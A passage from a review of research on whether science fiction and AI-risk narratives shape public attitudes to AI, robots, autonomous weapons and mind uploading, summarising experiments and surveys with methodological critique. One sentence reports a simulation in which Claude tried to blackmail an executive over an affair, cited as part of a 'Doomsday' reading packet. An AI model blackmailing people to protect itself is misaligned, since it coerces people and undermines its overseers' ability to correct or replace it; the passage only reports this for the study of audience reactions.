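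The *Divergent* clips come closest to a story about surveillance. In them, the government implants tracking devices in members of one faction and uses the devices to control their minds, and people fighting back smash surveillance equipment. Viewers became more willing to justify violent protest and armed rebellion, but the trackers may not have contributed to this effect, since the *Hunger Games* clips had much the same effect without any implants. Jones and Paris's notes on their questionnaire mention an item on how important surveillance is as an issue, but the tables in their appendix don't include the answers.

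Those tables also don't show what viewers thought of the trackers themselves. Some may have blamed the trackers, and others only the government that used them. To distinguish these views, an experimenter could show people the *Divergent* clips and then ask whether police should be allowed to track suspects with implants, and whether a hospital should be allowed to offer a tracking implant to a patient with dementia who keeps getting lost.

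## Experiments on fictional AI, robots and autonomous weapons

Experimenters have studied fictional robots and AI more often than fictional surveillance, but they have rarely shown participants a whole dystopian story. Some only mentioned science fiction films or showed a picture of a famous villain. Others used complete stories about friendly robots, or nonfiction warnings about AI.

### Calling a weapon a "killer robot"

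Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without waiting for a person's approval. Activists who want a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the name borrows from films to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that this complaint makes sense only if the name does frighten people. She surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether it does and reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Half answered a question about weapons in dry military language, and half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question referred either to a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or to the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

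Nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed the weapons, and changing the name made almost no difference. With 500 people answering each version, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the name may still have a small effect, but it can't account for most of the opposition.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young also asked whether films affect opinions about autonomous weapons, in a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so they had been reminded of science fiction, and the other half saw it afterwards.

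The label again made no difference, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two reports could be based on the same survey. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole either. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if they had gone through the list first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in Good Authority, and they found it only among the most devoted fans.

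When researchers randomly assign which question people answer first, the two halves of the sample should be alike. But people choose for themselves how many robot films to watch as teenagers, so heavy and light viewers may have differed before they saw any. Someone who loves science fiction may also follow technology news, know how often software fails, or distrust the army, and any of these could make them oppose autonomous weapons.

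The reminder helps a little with this problem. Heavy viewers were randomly assigned to see the list of film titles first or not, and those who saw it first were more opposed. If their opposition came entirely from distrust of the army, the list should not have increased it. Films therefore probably contribute something to fans' opinions, at least when fans are thinking of them. This conclusion is tentative because an effect in a single subgroup could be due to chance.

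The lack of an effect on the wider public is harder to interpret. Americans in both halves of the sample had decades to absorb *The Terminator* before anyone surveyed them. If the films had already made nearly everybody wary, a list of titles would have added nothing, and the results would have looked the same as if the films had never mattered. *Adopting AI* (2023) found low support for autonomous weapons in surveys from 2018 and 2020 and suggests that films like *The Terminator* may be partly responsible, but its surveys did not test this.

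Young and Carpenter have some evidence against that suggestion. When they asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed autonomous weapons, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. People don't always know where their worries come from, but these worries make sense without any influence from films. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment, examines three of them: that the weapons may cause accidents, that nobody may be clearly responsible for what they do, and that being killed by a machine is undignified.

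Watching many robot films also doesn't seem to turn people against robots in general. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study of visitors to a London cinema event, found that people who had seen more of these films had more positive attitudes to robots. These participants had also chosen for themselves which films to watch. The two findings are compatible, since someone may like robots and still not want the army to arm them.

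### Pictures of Skynet

News editors often illustrate articles about AI with a picture from a film. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 to test whether such pictures affect opinion.

Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read a "social progress" sentence, which reported a view that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which reported a view that AI is dangerous and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none:

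- an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two real household robots
- the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film

The researchers assigned the sentence and the pictures at random, creating sixteen groups, so that they could test whether a picture's effect depended on the sentence beside it. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers on banning and averaged all three on a scale from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

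Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no sentence, whose average was 2.50. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence beside pictures of Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence beside pictures of the Echo and Siri.

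That half-point gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups. Each group had only about 120 people, so the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 even if the sentences and pictures had no effect. Together, the sentences and pictures accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Still, the extreme groups were the two in which the picture suited the words, as expected from some earlier research on pictures and text.

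Bingaman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known what to conclude from the pictures alone. A viewer who sees only a photograph of a Terminator could take it as a warning about AI, a joke or a reminder of a good film. Putting such a photograph above a dry article on chatbots may therefore do little to change readers' opinions, but it could add to the effect of an alarming article.

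Participants saw pictures from fiction, but they did not watch Skynet act in a story. With no plot or characters to follow, they had little chance to become absorbed. The experiment is evidence about how people use their memory of a film, but it cannot show what they would think of AI after watching one.

### Stories about friendly robots

Robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy, a reaction known as the *uncanny valley*. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) tested whether a story could reduce this unease by helping people make sense of the robot. Their 75 participants met Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that reproduces a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Beforehand, they read a short story about Telenoid, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing.

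Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. They also thought it more human-like, which statistically accounted for the reduced eeriness. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the experiment took place at a technology museum in Austria, with 72 participants randomly assigned what to read. The operator didn't know what each person had read, and so could not have been friendlier to those who had read the story.

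The leaflet makes this a useful test of fiction because it shows that not just any information about Telenoid would have had the same effect. With about 25 people in each group, a difference normally has to exceed half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the observed difference must have been fairly large. However, small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it, so the true effect may be smaller.

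In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two full-length science fiction films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), a retired jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Students found the two films equally absorbing, so any difference in their views of robots is unlikely to be due to one film being duller.

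Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot could do for an elderly person, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. One statement on the scale was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". The students had just watched a robot care for an old man for an hour and a half, so the scale partly tests whether they remembered the film. But David Kirby's diegetic prototypes should begin to work this way, because viewers can hardly want a device without some idea of what it does.

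The film had no clear effect on whether students would use such a robot or get one for a relative. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher, but the margin of error runs from about a third of a point lower to two-thirds of a point higher. Appel and colleagues nevertheless report that the film increased willingness indirectly, through three steps:

1. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that robot carers fitted the student's own principles.
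3. Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points. Only the first step is experimental, because students were randomly assigned to see the film but not to feel that robots suited their principles. A student who had always liked robots might find the idea clear, approve of it and want one, whatever film they saw. The overall difference was smaller than 0.30, so the film must also have had effects in the opposite direction. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot carer may put some people off.

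Neither robot study used the kind of frightening story that concerns critics of dystopias. Appel and colleagues warn that stories in which human arrogance produces a dangerous new technology might have more negative results. A film about a murderous robot carer could give viewers just as clear an idea of the machine but make them less keen to own one, in which case it would have worked as a warning.

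### Warnings that are meant as fact

Newspapers and scientists also warn that AI could escape human control. Critics object that these warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

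ChatGPT rewrote real news headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the different messages would read alike. Participants saw five headlines about AI catastrophes, five about AI's present harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

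The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. Those ratings would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for testing so many, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating rose by a non-significant 0.11 points. The margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

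These experiments are good evidence that reading about a distant disaster does not make people indifferent to a present one. But participants could give both high ratings, whereas a minister or a newspaper editor has to divide a limited budget or a limited number of pages between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, similarly accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

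The same overview suggests that describing AI as if it were a person may make such dangers easier to imagine. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of this language on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions, one with this language and one without it. The first version states that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

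The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Like Carpenter's results on "killer robots", this suggests that critics overestimate the short-term effect of vivid wording.

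Another 97 of the 815 participants read a nonfiction packet called "Doomsday". It combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic that described a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive over an affair.

After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if answers changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors do not measure how much the answers changed.

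The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set of questions may itself have prompted gloomier answers. The result for the effect on society doesn't have this problem, because that question was the same both times. For both results, though, the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and some readers may have guessed what the packet was meant to do.

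The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, even though loss of control was one of its main themes. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that alarming stories make people believe in the particular disaster they describe. Such stories may give people a worse opinion of the technology in general.

### Writing yourself into a bad future

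In all these experiments somebody else had written the text, but Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had participants write stories about their own lives after something had gone wrong. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. A language model used the answers to write a personal opening, and participants continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore.

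The invented stories were not science fiction about AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894, they imagined a day when a cyberattack disabled satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, and the other used the same writing system to describe something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

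The table shows the personal stories' advantage over each comparison group, in standard deviations. "Closeness" means how relevant and easy to imagine the problem felt.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
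| Policy attitudes | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The task itself accounts for part of the effect on closeness, because one question asked participants whether they could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them just after they had spent six minutes imagining it. The policy questions are a better test, and their results differed greatly between the two subjects.

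Subtracting one comparison from the other also gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's story alone. The story made the problems feel closer by about half a standard deviation, but it shifted policy attitudes by little more than a tenth of a standard deviation for satellites and not at all for science funding. An ordinary story can evidently make a danger feel closer without changing what people want the government to do about it.

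Ashkinaze and colleagues think the satellite stories changed more minds because fewer people already had firm opinions on the subject. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, the personal stories improved attitudes among people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest. The researchers also changed their policy questions between the experiments, which may explain some of the difference. If prior opinions are the main reason, a film about an obscure surveillance technique should change more minds than another film about killer robots.

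Some participants complained that 14 months was too long to wait, and one called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more, so a story can apparently persuade people on average even if some find it far-fetched. Others said they became so interested in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. A dystopia that follows one likeable victim may have the same weakness, because viewers can become absorbed in whether she escapes and give little thought to the law that put her in danger.

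### What the materials were and what they measured

The experiments differ in how much fiction they used and in which responses they measured. None of them measured imitation in design.

| Material | Was it fiction? | Outcomes it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" label and list of films | Names from fiction, no story | Support for autonomous weapons |
| Pictures of Skynet and Ultron | Images from fiction, no story | Support for AI |
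| Story about Telenoid | Yes | Unease on meeting a robot |
| *Robot and Frank* | Yes | Ease of imagining, willingness to use a robot |
| Headlines about AI catastrophe | No | Judgements of capability, likelihood and impact |
| Doomsday packet | No | General opinion of AI, confidence in testing, fear of losing control |
| Stories about one's own life | Invented, but not about AI | Ease of imagining, support for policies, intention to vote |

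The two complete stories about robots were not dystopias, and the materials that presented AI as dangerous were names, pictures and factual texts. Jones and Paris used dystopian stories, but they asked about rebellion and trust in government. These experiments therefore don't show how a complete AI dystopia affects people's views of AI.

They also leave open how long most of the effects last. Only Appel and colleagues questioned their participants again on a later day.

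## Surveys comparing science fiction viewers with other people

Much of the science fiction on screen shows technology going badly wrong, but surveys more often find that the people who watch the most are less wary of new technology. This suggests that audiences don't mostly take these stories as warnings. Researchers have linked watching science fiction with support for therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes, though fans' opposition to autonomous weapons looks like an exception.

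Surveys can cover years of viewing, so they suit a theory like cultivation better than showing people half an hour of clips does. But people choose what they watch, so a survey that finds fans more favourable to a technology does not by itself show that the films caused this.

### Uploading minds and remaking planets

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, which would copy a person's consciousness into a computer, and terraforming, which would change another planet's environment so that people could live there. Neither technology exists yet. The *Journal of Science Communication* published the results in 2025.

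Fiction has shown both mind uploading and terraforming as beneficial and as horrifying. In the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero", two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, but in "White Christmas", a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. The Genesis device in *Star Trek: The Wrath of Khan* can bring a lifeless planet to life, but if used on an inhabited planet, it would wipe out everything living there.

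The researchers asked people how often they watched science fiction films or television, on a four-step scale from less than a few times a month (0) to nearly every day (3). Those who watched at least a few times a month also reported how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt, which was the measure of narrative transportation. All respondents said how closely they followed news about science and technology. They then rated how much they supported developing each technology, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), and how likely they thought it was that people would develop it, from 0 to 3.

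The table shows how many points each answer rose with each step up in viewing or following the news. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, religion, political ideology and total time spent watching television and films. The "overall" column includes any part of the link that was mediated by absorption.

| Outcome | Viewing, overall | Part running through absorption | Following science news |
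|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.42 |
| Support for terraforming | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Thinks mind uploading likely | Not significant | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Thinks terraforming likely | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The link between watching science fiction and supporting mind uploading is fairly large. For people who are average in other respects, the figures imply a score of about 1.3 among those who seldom watch science fiction and about 2.2 among those who watch it nearly every day. A score of 2 is neutral, so the first group leans against the technology and the second leans slightly in favour.

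Watching a lot of television and films in general was not associated with any of the four answers, so the link has something to do with science fiction in particular. But the researchers did not ask which science fiction people watched. A daily viewer might watch only *Star Trek*, or a lot of *Black Mirror*. The survey therefore shows that science fiction viewers as a group are more favourable to the technologies in dystopias, but it can't show whether this is true of people who watch dystopias.

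The researchers had expected frequent viewers to support both technologies more than other people did and to think them more likely to be developed. They also expected absorption to explain part of the difference. Absorption accounted for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but almost none of the link for mind uploading. Frequent viewers were more supportive of mind uploading, but they were not clearly more likely to think that anyone would develop it.

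The measure of absorption makes even the terraforming result hard to interpret. The researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who seldom watched science fiction, since those people never answered the question. Someone who was deeply absorbed in the one science fiction film they saw last year would score the same as a regular viewer who feels nothing. The absorption score is therefore partly a second measure of viewing, and some of the effect attributed to absorption may be due to viewing. Someone who already wants to live on Mars will also become absorbed more easily in a film set there, so the attitude may cause the absorption.

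### How selection alone could produce the link

The link between viewing and support has three plausible explanations. The stories may create interest in the technology, people who are already interested may choose the stories, or some other trait, such as youth, may lead people to both.

David Kirby favours the idea that even frightening stories create interest. One of his cases is *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality that he thinks helped create enthusiasm for the technology. Appel and colleagues' experiment with *Robot and Frank* gives this explanation limited support, because the film gave students a much better idea of what a robot carer is but did not clearly make them more willing to use one.

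Selection can produce the same survey result even if films have no effect. In a hypothetical village of 200 adults, half love new technology. Of these 100 enthusiasts, 70 watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20 of the other 100. Sixty per cent of the enthusiasts and 20 per cent of the others support mind uploading, whatever they watch.

| | Heavy viewers who support it | Light viewers who support it |
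|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Other villagers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Whole village | 46 of 90 (51%) | 34 of 110 (31%) |

A researcher who surveyed the village would find heavy viewers 20 percentage points more supportive than light viewers, even though no film has changed anyone's mind. The gap exists because most heavy viewers are enthusiasts and most light viewers are not.

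Selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose grim films work as warnings and lower support among heavy viewers by ten points in both groups, to 50 per cent of enthusiasts and 10 per cent of the others. Then 37 of the 90 heavy viewers, or 41 per cent, still support mind uploading, compared with 31 per cent of light viewers. This could explain why a mostly dark genre has such optimistic fans, even if the films have made them less optimistic than they would otherwise have been.

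The American survey acknowledges that its data cannot show what causes what, but suggests that few people have opinions about mind uploading or terraforming strong enough to affect what they watch. That is probably true, but selection doesn't require such specific opinions. In the imaginary village, people only had to like technology in general to choose the films, and many people have liked or disliked technology since childhood.

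The figures for science news fit this explanation. People who followed science news closely were more favourable on all four questions, and this link was at least as strong as the link with watching science fiction. News reports may have persuaded them, but a general liking for science and technology would also lead people to read the news, watch the films and support the inventions.

### Adjusting for other traits

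If the researcher in the village knew who the enthusiasts were, comparing heavy and light viewers within each row of the table would show no gap. Statistical adjustment does roughly this for many traits at once. It removes only the differences in traits that the survey measured, and only part of those differences if the measurement was crude.

In the American survey, the link between viewing and support remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Both traits could influence viewing as well as support. Men and younger people in the survey were more favourable to both technologies. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report in *Scary Robots* that British men were also more likely than women to have heard certain stories about AI, including the one in which it becomes more powerful than people. They suggest that this is because writers and publishers aimed science fiction at adolescent boys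 for most of its history.

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, tested a wider range of traits. Across four studies, 952 people read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated how strongly they approved or disapproved.

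People who knew and liked science fiction approved of the procedure considerably more. The link held after the researchers controlled for personality, values, a tendency to think rationally and the ability to judge what other people are thinking or feeling from their faces. It also did not depend on whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or on whether his body died. People who valued purity or had a strong sense of sexual disgust condemned the procedure more, while people anxious about death were more accepting.

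These results make it less likely that a well-known personality difference explains the link, but Laakasuo and colleagues could not rule out selection. Although they varied parts of the story experimentally, they could not assign people to be long-time science fiction fans. Their 12-item scale also mixes exposure with liking. For example, a person could agree with the item "I think science fiction is an interesting topic" because they already found ideas like mind uploading interesting.

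Laakasuo and colleagues prefer the explanation that stories make a strange idea familiar. A LessWrong post, *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, quotes their argument that older people condemn mind upload more, partly because they did not meet the idea in books and films when young. That would be a slow version of Kirby's effect, in which people stop being disgusted by uploaded minds after seeing many of them on screen. However, older people differ from younger ones in many ways besides the films they grew up with, so the age difference is weak evidence for this explanation.

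### The same people six months later

Asking the same people twice gives a better idea of what comes first. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) resurveyed people on whom Bingaman and colleagues had tested pictures of Skynet in March 2020. That autumn, 1,205 of the original 1,936 rated their support for AI on the same scale from 0 to 4.

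The researchers predicted each person's autumn answer from their March answer, how much science fiction they watched and many other characteristics. Suppose two people both scored 2.5 in March, and one of them watches science fiction nearly every day. The frequent viewer should on average score higher than the other by autumn if the genre makes people keener on AI, and lower if it makes them more fearful. Their earlier liking for AI can't explain such a difference, because they had the same score in March.

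Science fiction viewing did not predict any change. Each step up in viewing went with a rise of 0.02 points, and given the margin of error, the lightest and heaviest viewers are unlikely to differ by more than about a quarter of a point. Following technology news did predict a change, of about 0.3 points between people who rarely followed it and those who followed it almost daily, so the method could detect a modest effect.

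A six-month period may miss the films that influenced a fan most, because the fan may have seen them long before. Light viewers have also seen many of these films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If a single film is enough to produce an effect, surveys comparing heavy and light viewers would therefore understate it.

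But fans did not differ significantly from other people in March 2020 either. They should have differed by then if years of viewing had made them much keener on AI or much more afraid of it. The *Journal of Science Communication* survey cites Brewer and colleagues as evidence that fans support AI more, but the overall results don't show this.

The two surveys adjusted for different things, which may explain why only one found a link with viewing. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for how much people relied on technology in daily life and how much they deferred to scientists, both of which were associated with support for AI. The survey on mind uploading measured neither, and adjusting for them might have weakened the link it found.

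The technologies also differ in how familiar they are. Americans in 2020 could read about AI in the newspaper and talk to it at home, so films were just one of many sources of ideas about it. Few people hear much about mind uploading outside fiction, so films have more room to shape what they think of it. The evidence against an effect on views of AI therefore applies less to obscure technologies.

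Brewer and colleagues found that viewing science fiction mattered in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans scored 2.89 and people who never watched it scored 2.30. Among people who ignored technology news, fans and non-viewers scored almost the same. By contrast, fans who often discussed technology with friends and family scored lower (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65).

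The researchers suggest that news reports, which mostly presented AI as progress, encouraged fans to remember the friendly machines and dismiss the murderous ones. Conversation may have had the opposite effect, because murderous machines are more fun to talk about. Both ideas are reasonable, and they would mean that a film's effect depends on what its viewers read and whom they talk to afterwards. But the combinations together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's answers. The researchers also had not predicted the direction of the result for fans who talked, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

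The March survey also asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11 per cent named something from science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and heavy viewers were more likely to do so. People who named a film were no more opposed to AI than others, so a film can evidently come to mind first without being a reason for someone's opinion. Those who described AI as a danger, for example because it would take over the world, spy on people or eliminate jobs, were clearly more opposed.

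### Whether viewers agree that the films are dark

Optimism about AI among fans of dystopian films is puzzling only if audiences see the films as critics do. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 to rate how films, series and games portray AI. Critics routinely describe *Black Mirror* as dystopian, but in this survey 26 per cent of people thought its portrayal of AI was positive, 26 per cent negative and 40 per cent a mixture. Even for the *Terminator* films, more people chose "a mix of both" (40 per cent) than "negative" (35 per cent).

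There are plausible reasons for these ratings. The later *Terminator* films have a heroic robot as well as a murderous one, and *Black Mirror* tells a new story in each episode. People were also rating the AI in a series, not the society around it. Still, the ratings suggest that many viewers of a dystopia would not describe it as an attack on the technology. Those viewers could come away more interested in AI without having ignored any warning they noticed.

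Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI, but not how much science fiction they watched. It made little difference whether people named entertainment or the news. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, although one would expect films to have given them that idea.

It mattered more whether people thought entertainment portrays AI realistically. Leaving out neutral answers, 83 per cent of people who thought the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64 per cent of those who thought them unrealistic. Those who thought the portrayals realistic were also much more likely to say they could feel affection for an AI (42 per cent against 15).

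Nader and colleagues also report that people who found the portrayals realistic were more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. Their published counts put the shares at 24 and 19 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their significance test may have included people missing from those counts.

The same people were less likely to say that AI could replace human jobs (54 per cent against 69) or carry out surveillance (45 against 59). The researchers explain this by saying that killer robots and love affairs make good stories, whereas the news covers jobs and privacy. This explanation is doubtful for surveillance, which has been a staple of dystopias since Orwell. AI could already help with surveillance in 2020, so those who did not tick that box may simply have known less about AI.

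Again, it is unclear what causes what. A film that seems realistic may make people hopeful, but people who are already hopeful may also be more likely to say that entertainment is realistic. When asked, a hopeful person and a pessimist may both think of WALL-E and give opposite answers.

### Which stories worry people and which excite them

"Science fiction" also covers stories about very different futures. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain to rate eight of them, each reduced to a single sentence, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The stories came from Western fiction and other writing about AI, and formed four pairs of a hope and a matching fear. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

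| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| Revolutionise medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% |
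| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| Strengthen the country's military power | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer life excited more people than they worried. Cave and colleagues had also intended the perfect friend and the stronger army as hopes, but people found both more worrying than exciting. The researchers think people saw the dangers these hopes carried. Someone who hears about a perfect artificial friend, for example, may well think of the human friends it would replace.

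Across all eight stories, the share of people who knew a story had almost no relation to the share who were concerned by it. About as many people had heard the story that life will get easier as the story that people will be replaced, but four times as many worried about the second. If repetition alone made people afraid, the best-known stories should have worried the most people.

The survey did not measure how much science fiction people watched, so it cannot show whether fans react differently, but it does suggest why they might favour mind uploading and oppose autonomous weapons. Mind uploading offers a kind of immortality, one of the two promises that people liked, while autonomous weapons offer military power, which they mostly did not like. Mind uploading also resembles the worrying story of people becoming more machine than human. Fans who have seen "San Junipero" may still associate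 it first with the lovers, while people new to the idea may think first of the body on the floor.

### A review that blames fiction

By contrast, Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) conclude in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* that negative portrayals significantly increase fear and distrust of AI and hold back its adoption, especially among the young. Their paper is a systematic review of research from 2011 to 2023. Such a review would normally outweigh a single survey, because the reviewers gather all the relevant studies by a fixed procedure and so can't pick only the ones that suit their argument.

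This review gathered very few studies, nine according to its abstract and eight according to its text. Its search terms required phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes", so it could easily have missed a study that simply asked whether fans like AI. Several entries in its table could not have shown that films frighten people. One is a book on the ethics of AI and robots, although the review was supposed to include only journal articles. Another describes a course that uses science fiction to teach AI ethics, a third sorts more than 300 works into hopes and fears, and a fourth analyses 292 news articles about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The review cites the course paper and the news analysis as its evidence that young people are especially susceptible, but neither entry in the table describes a comparison between young and old.

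The review also includes Nader and colleagues' survey, and reports that people who got their information from entertainment were 1.39 times more likely to believe that AI could take jobs or carry out surveillance. The review omits that the figures were slightly higher for people who relied on the news, and that people who found on-screen AI realistic were more optimistic than those who did not.

The best evidence in the review comes from Liang and Lee, who used a nationally representative American sample in 2017 and found that people who watched science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The correlation was only 0.06, so viewing accounted for less than half of one per cent of the differences in fear. The table also credits a 2011 article, *The ethical landscape of robotics*, with a survey of the same fear in the same country, but this looks like Liang and Lee's study entered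 twice by mistake.

Even so, Bo and colleagues may be right that viewers are slightly more afraid, and the *Journal of Science Communication* survey's finding that they are more supportive may also be correct. Liang and Lee asked about fear of robots and AI, while the later survey measured support for developing mind uploading and terraforming. A fan who fears a robot uprising can still want people to terraform Mars, and would have raised the average in both surveys.

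## Interviews and audience studies: how people use the stories they know

A survey can record that someone watches science fiction and fears robots, but it seldom shows whether the person connects the two. Interviewers can ask, and they can also notice when people bring up a film without prompting. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pintér (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards.

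### Sixty students in Budapest

The students were between 19 and 23 years old. Vicsek and Pintér wanted people without expert knowledge, so they left out anyone who worked in IT or studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

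The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This design separates how easily students can imagine a future from how likely they think it is.

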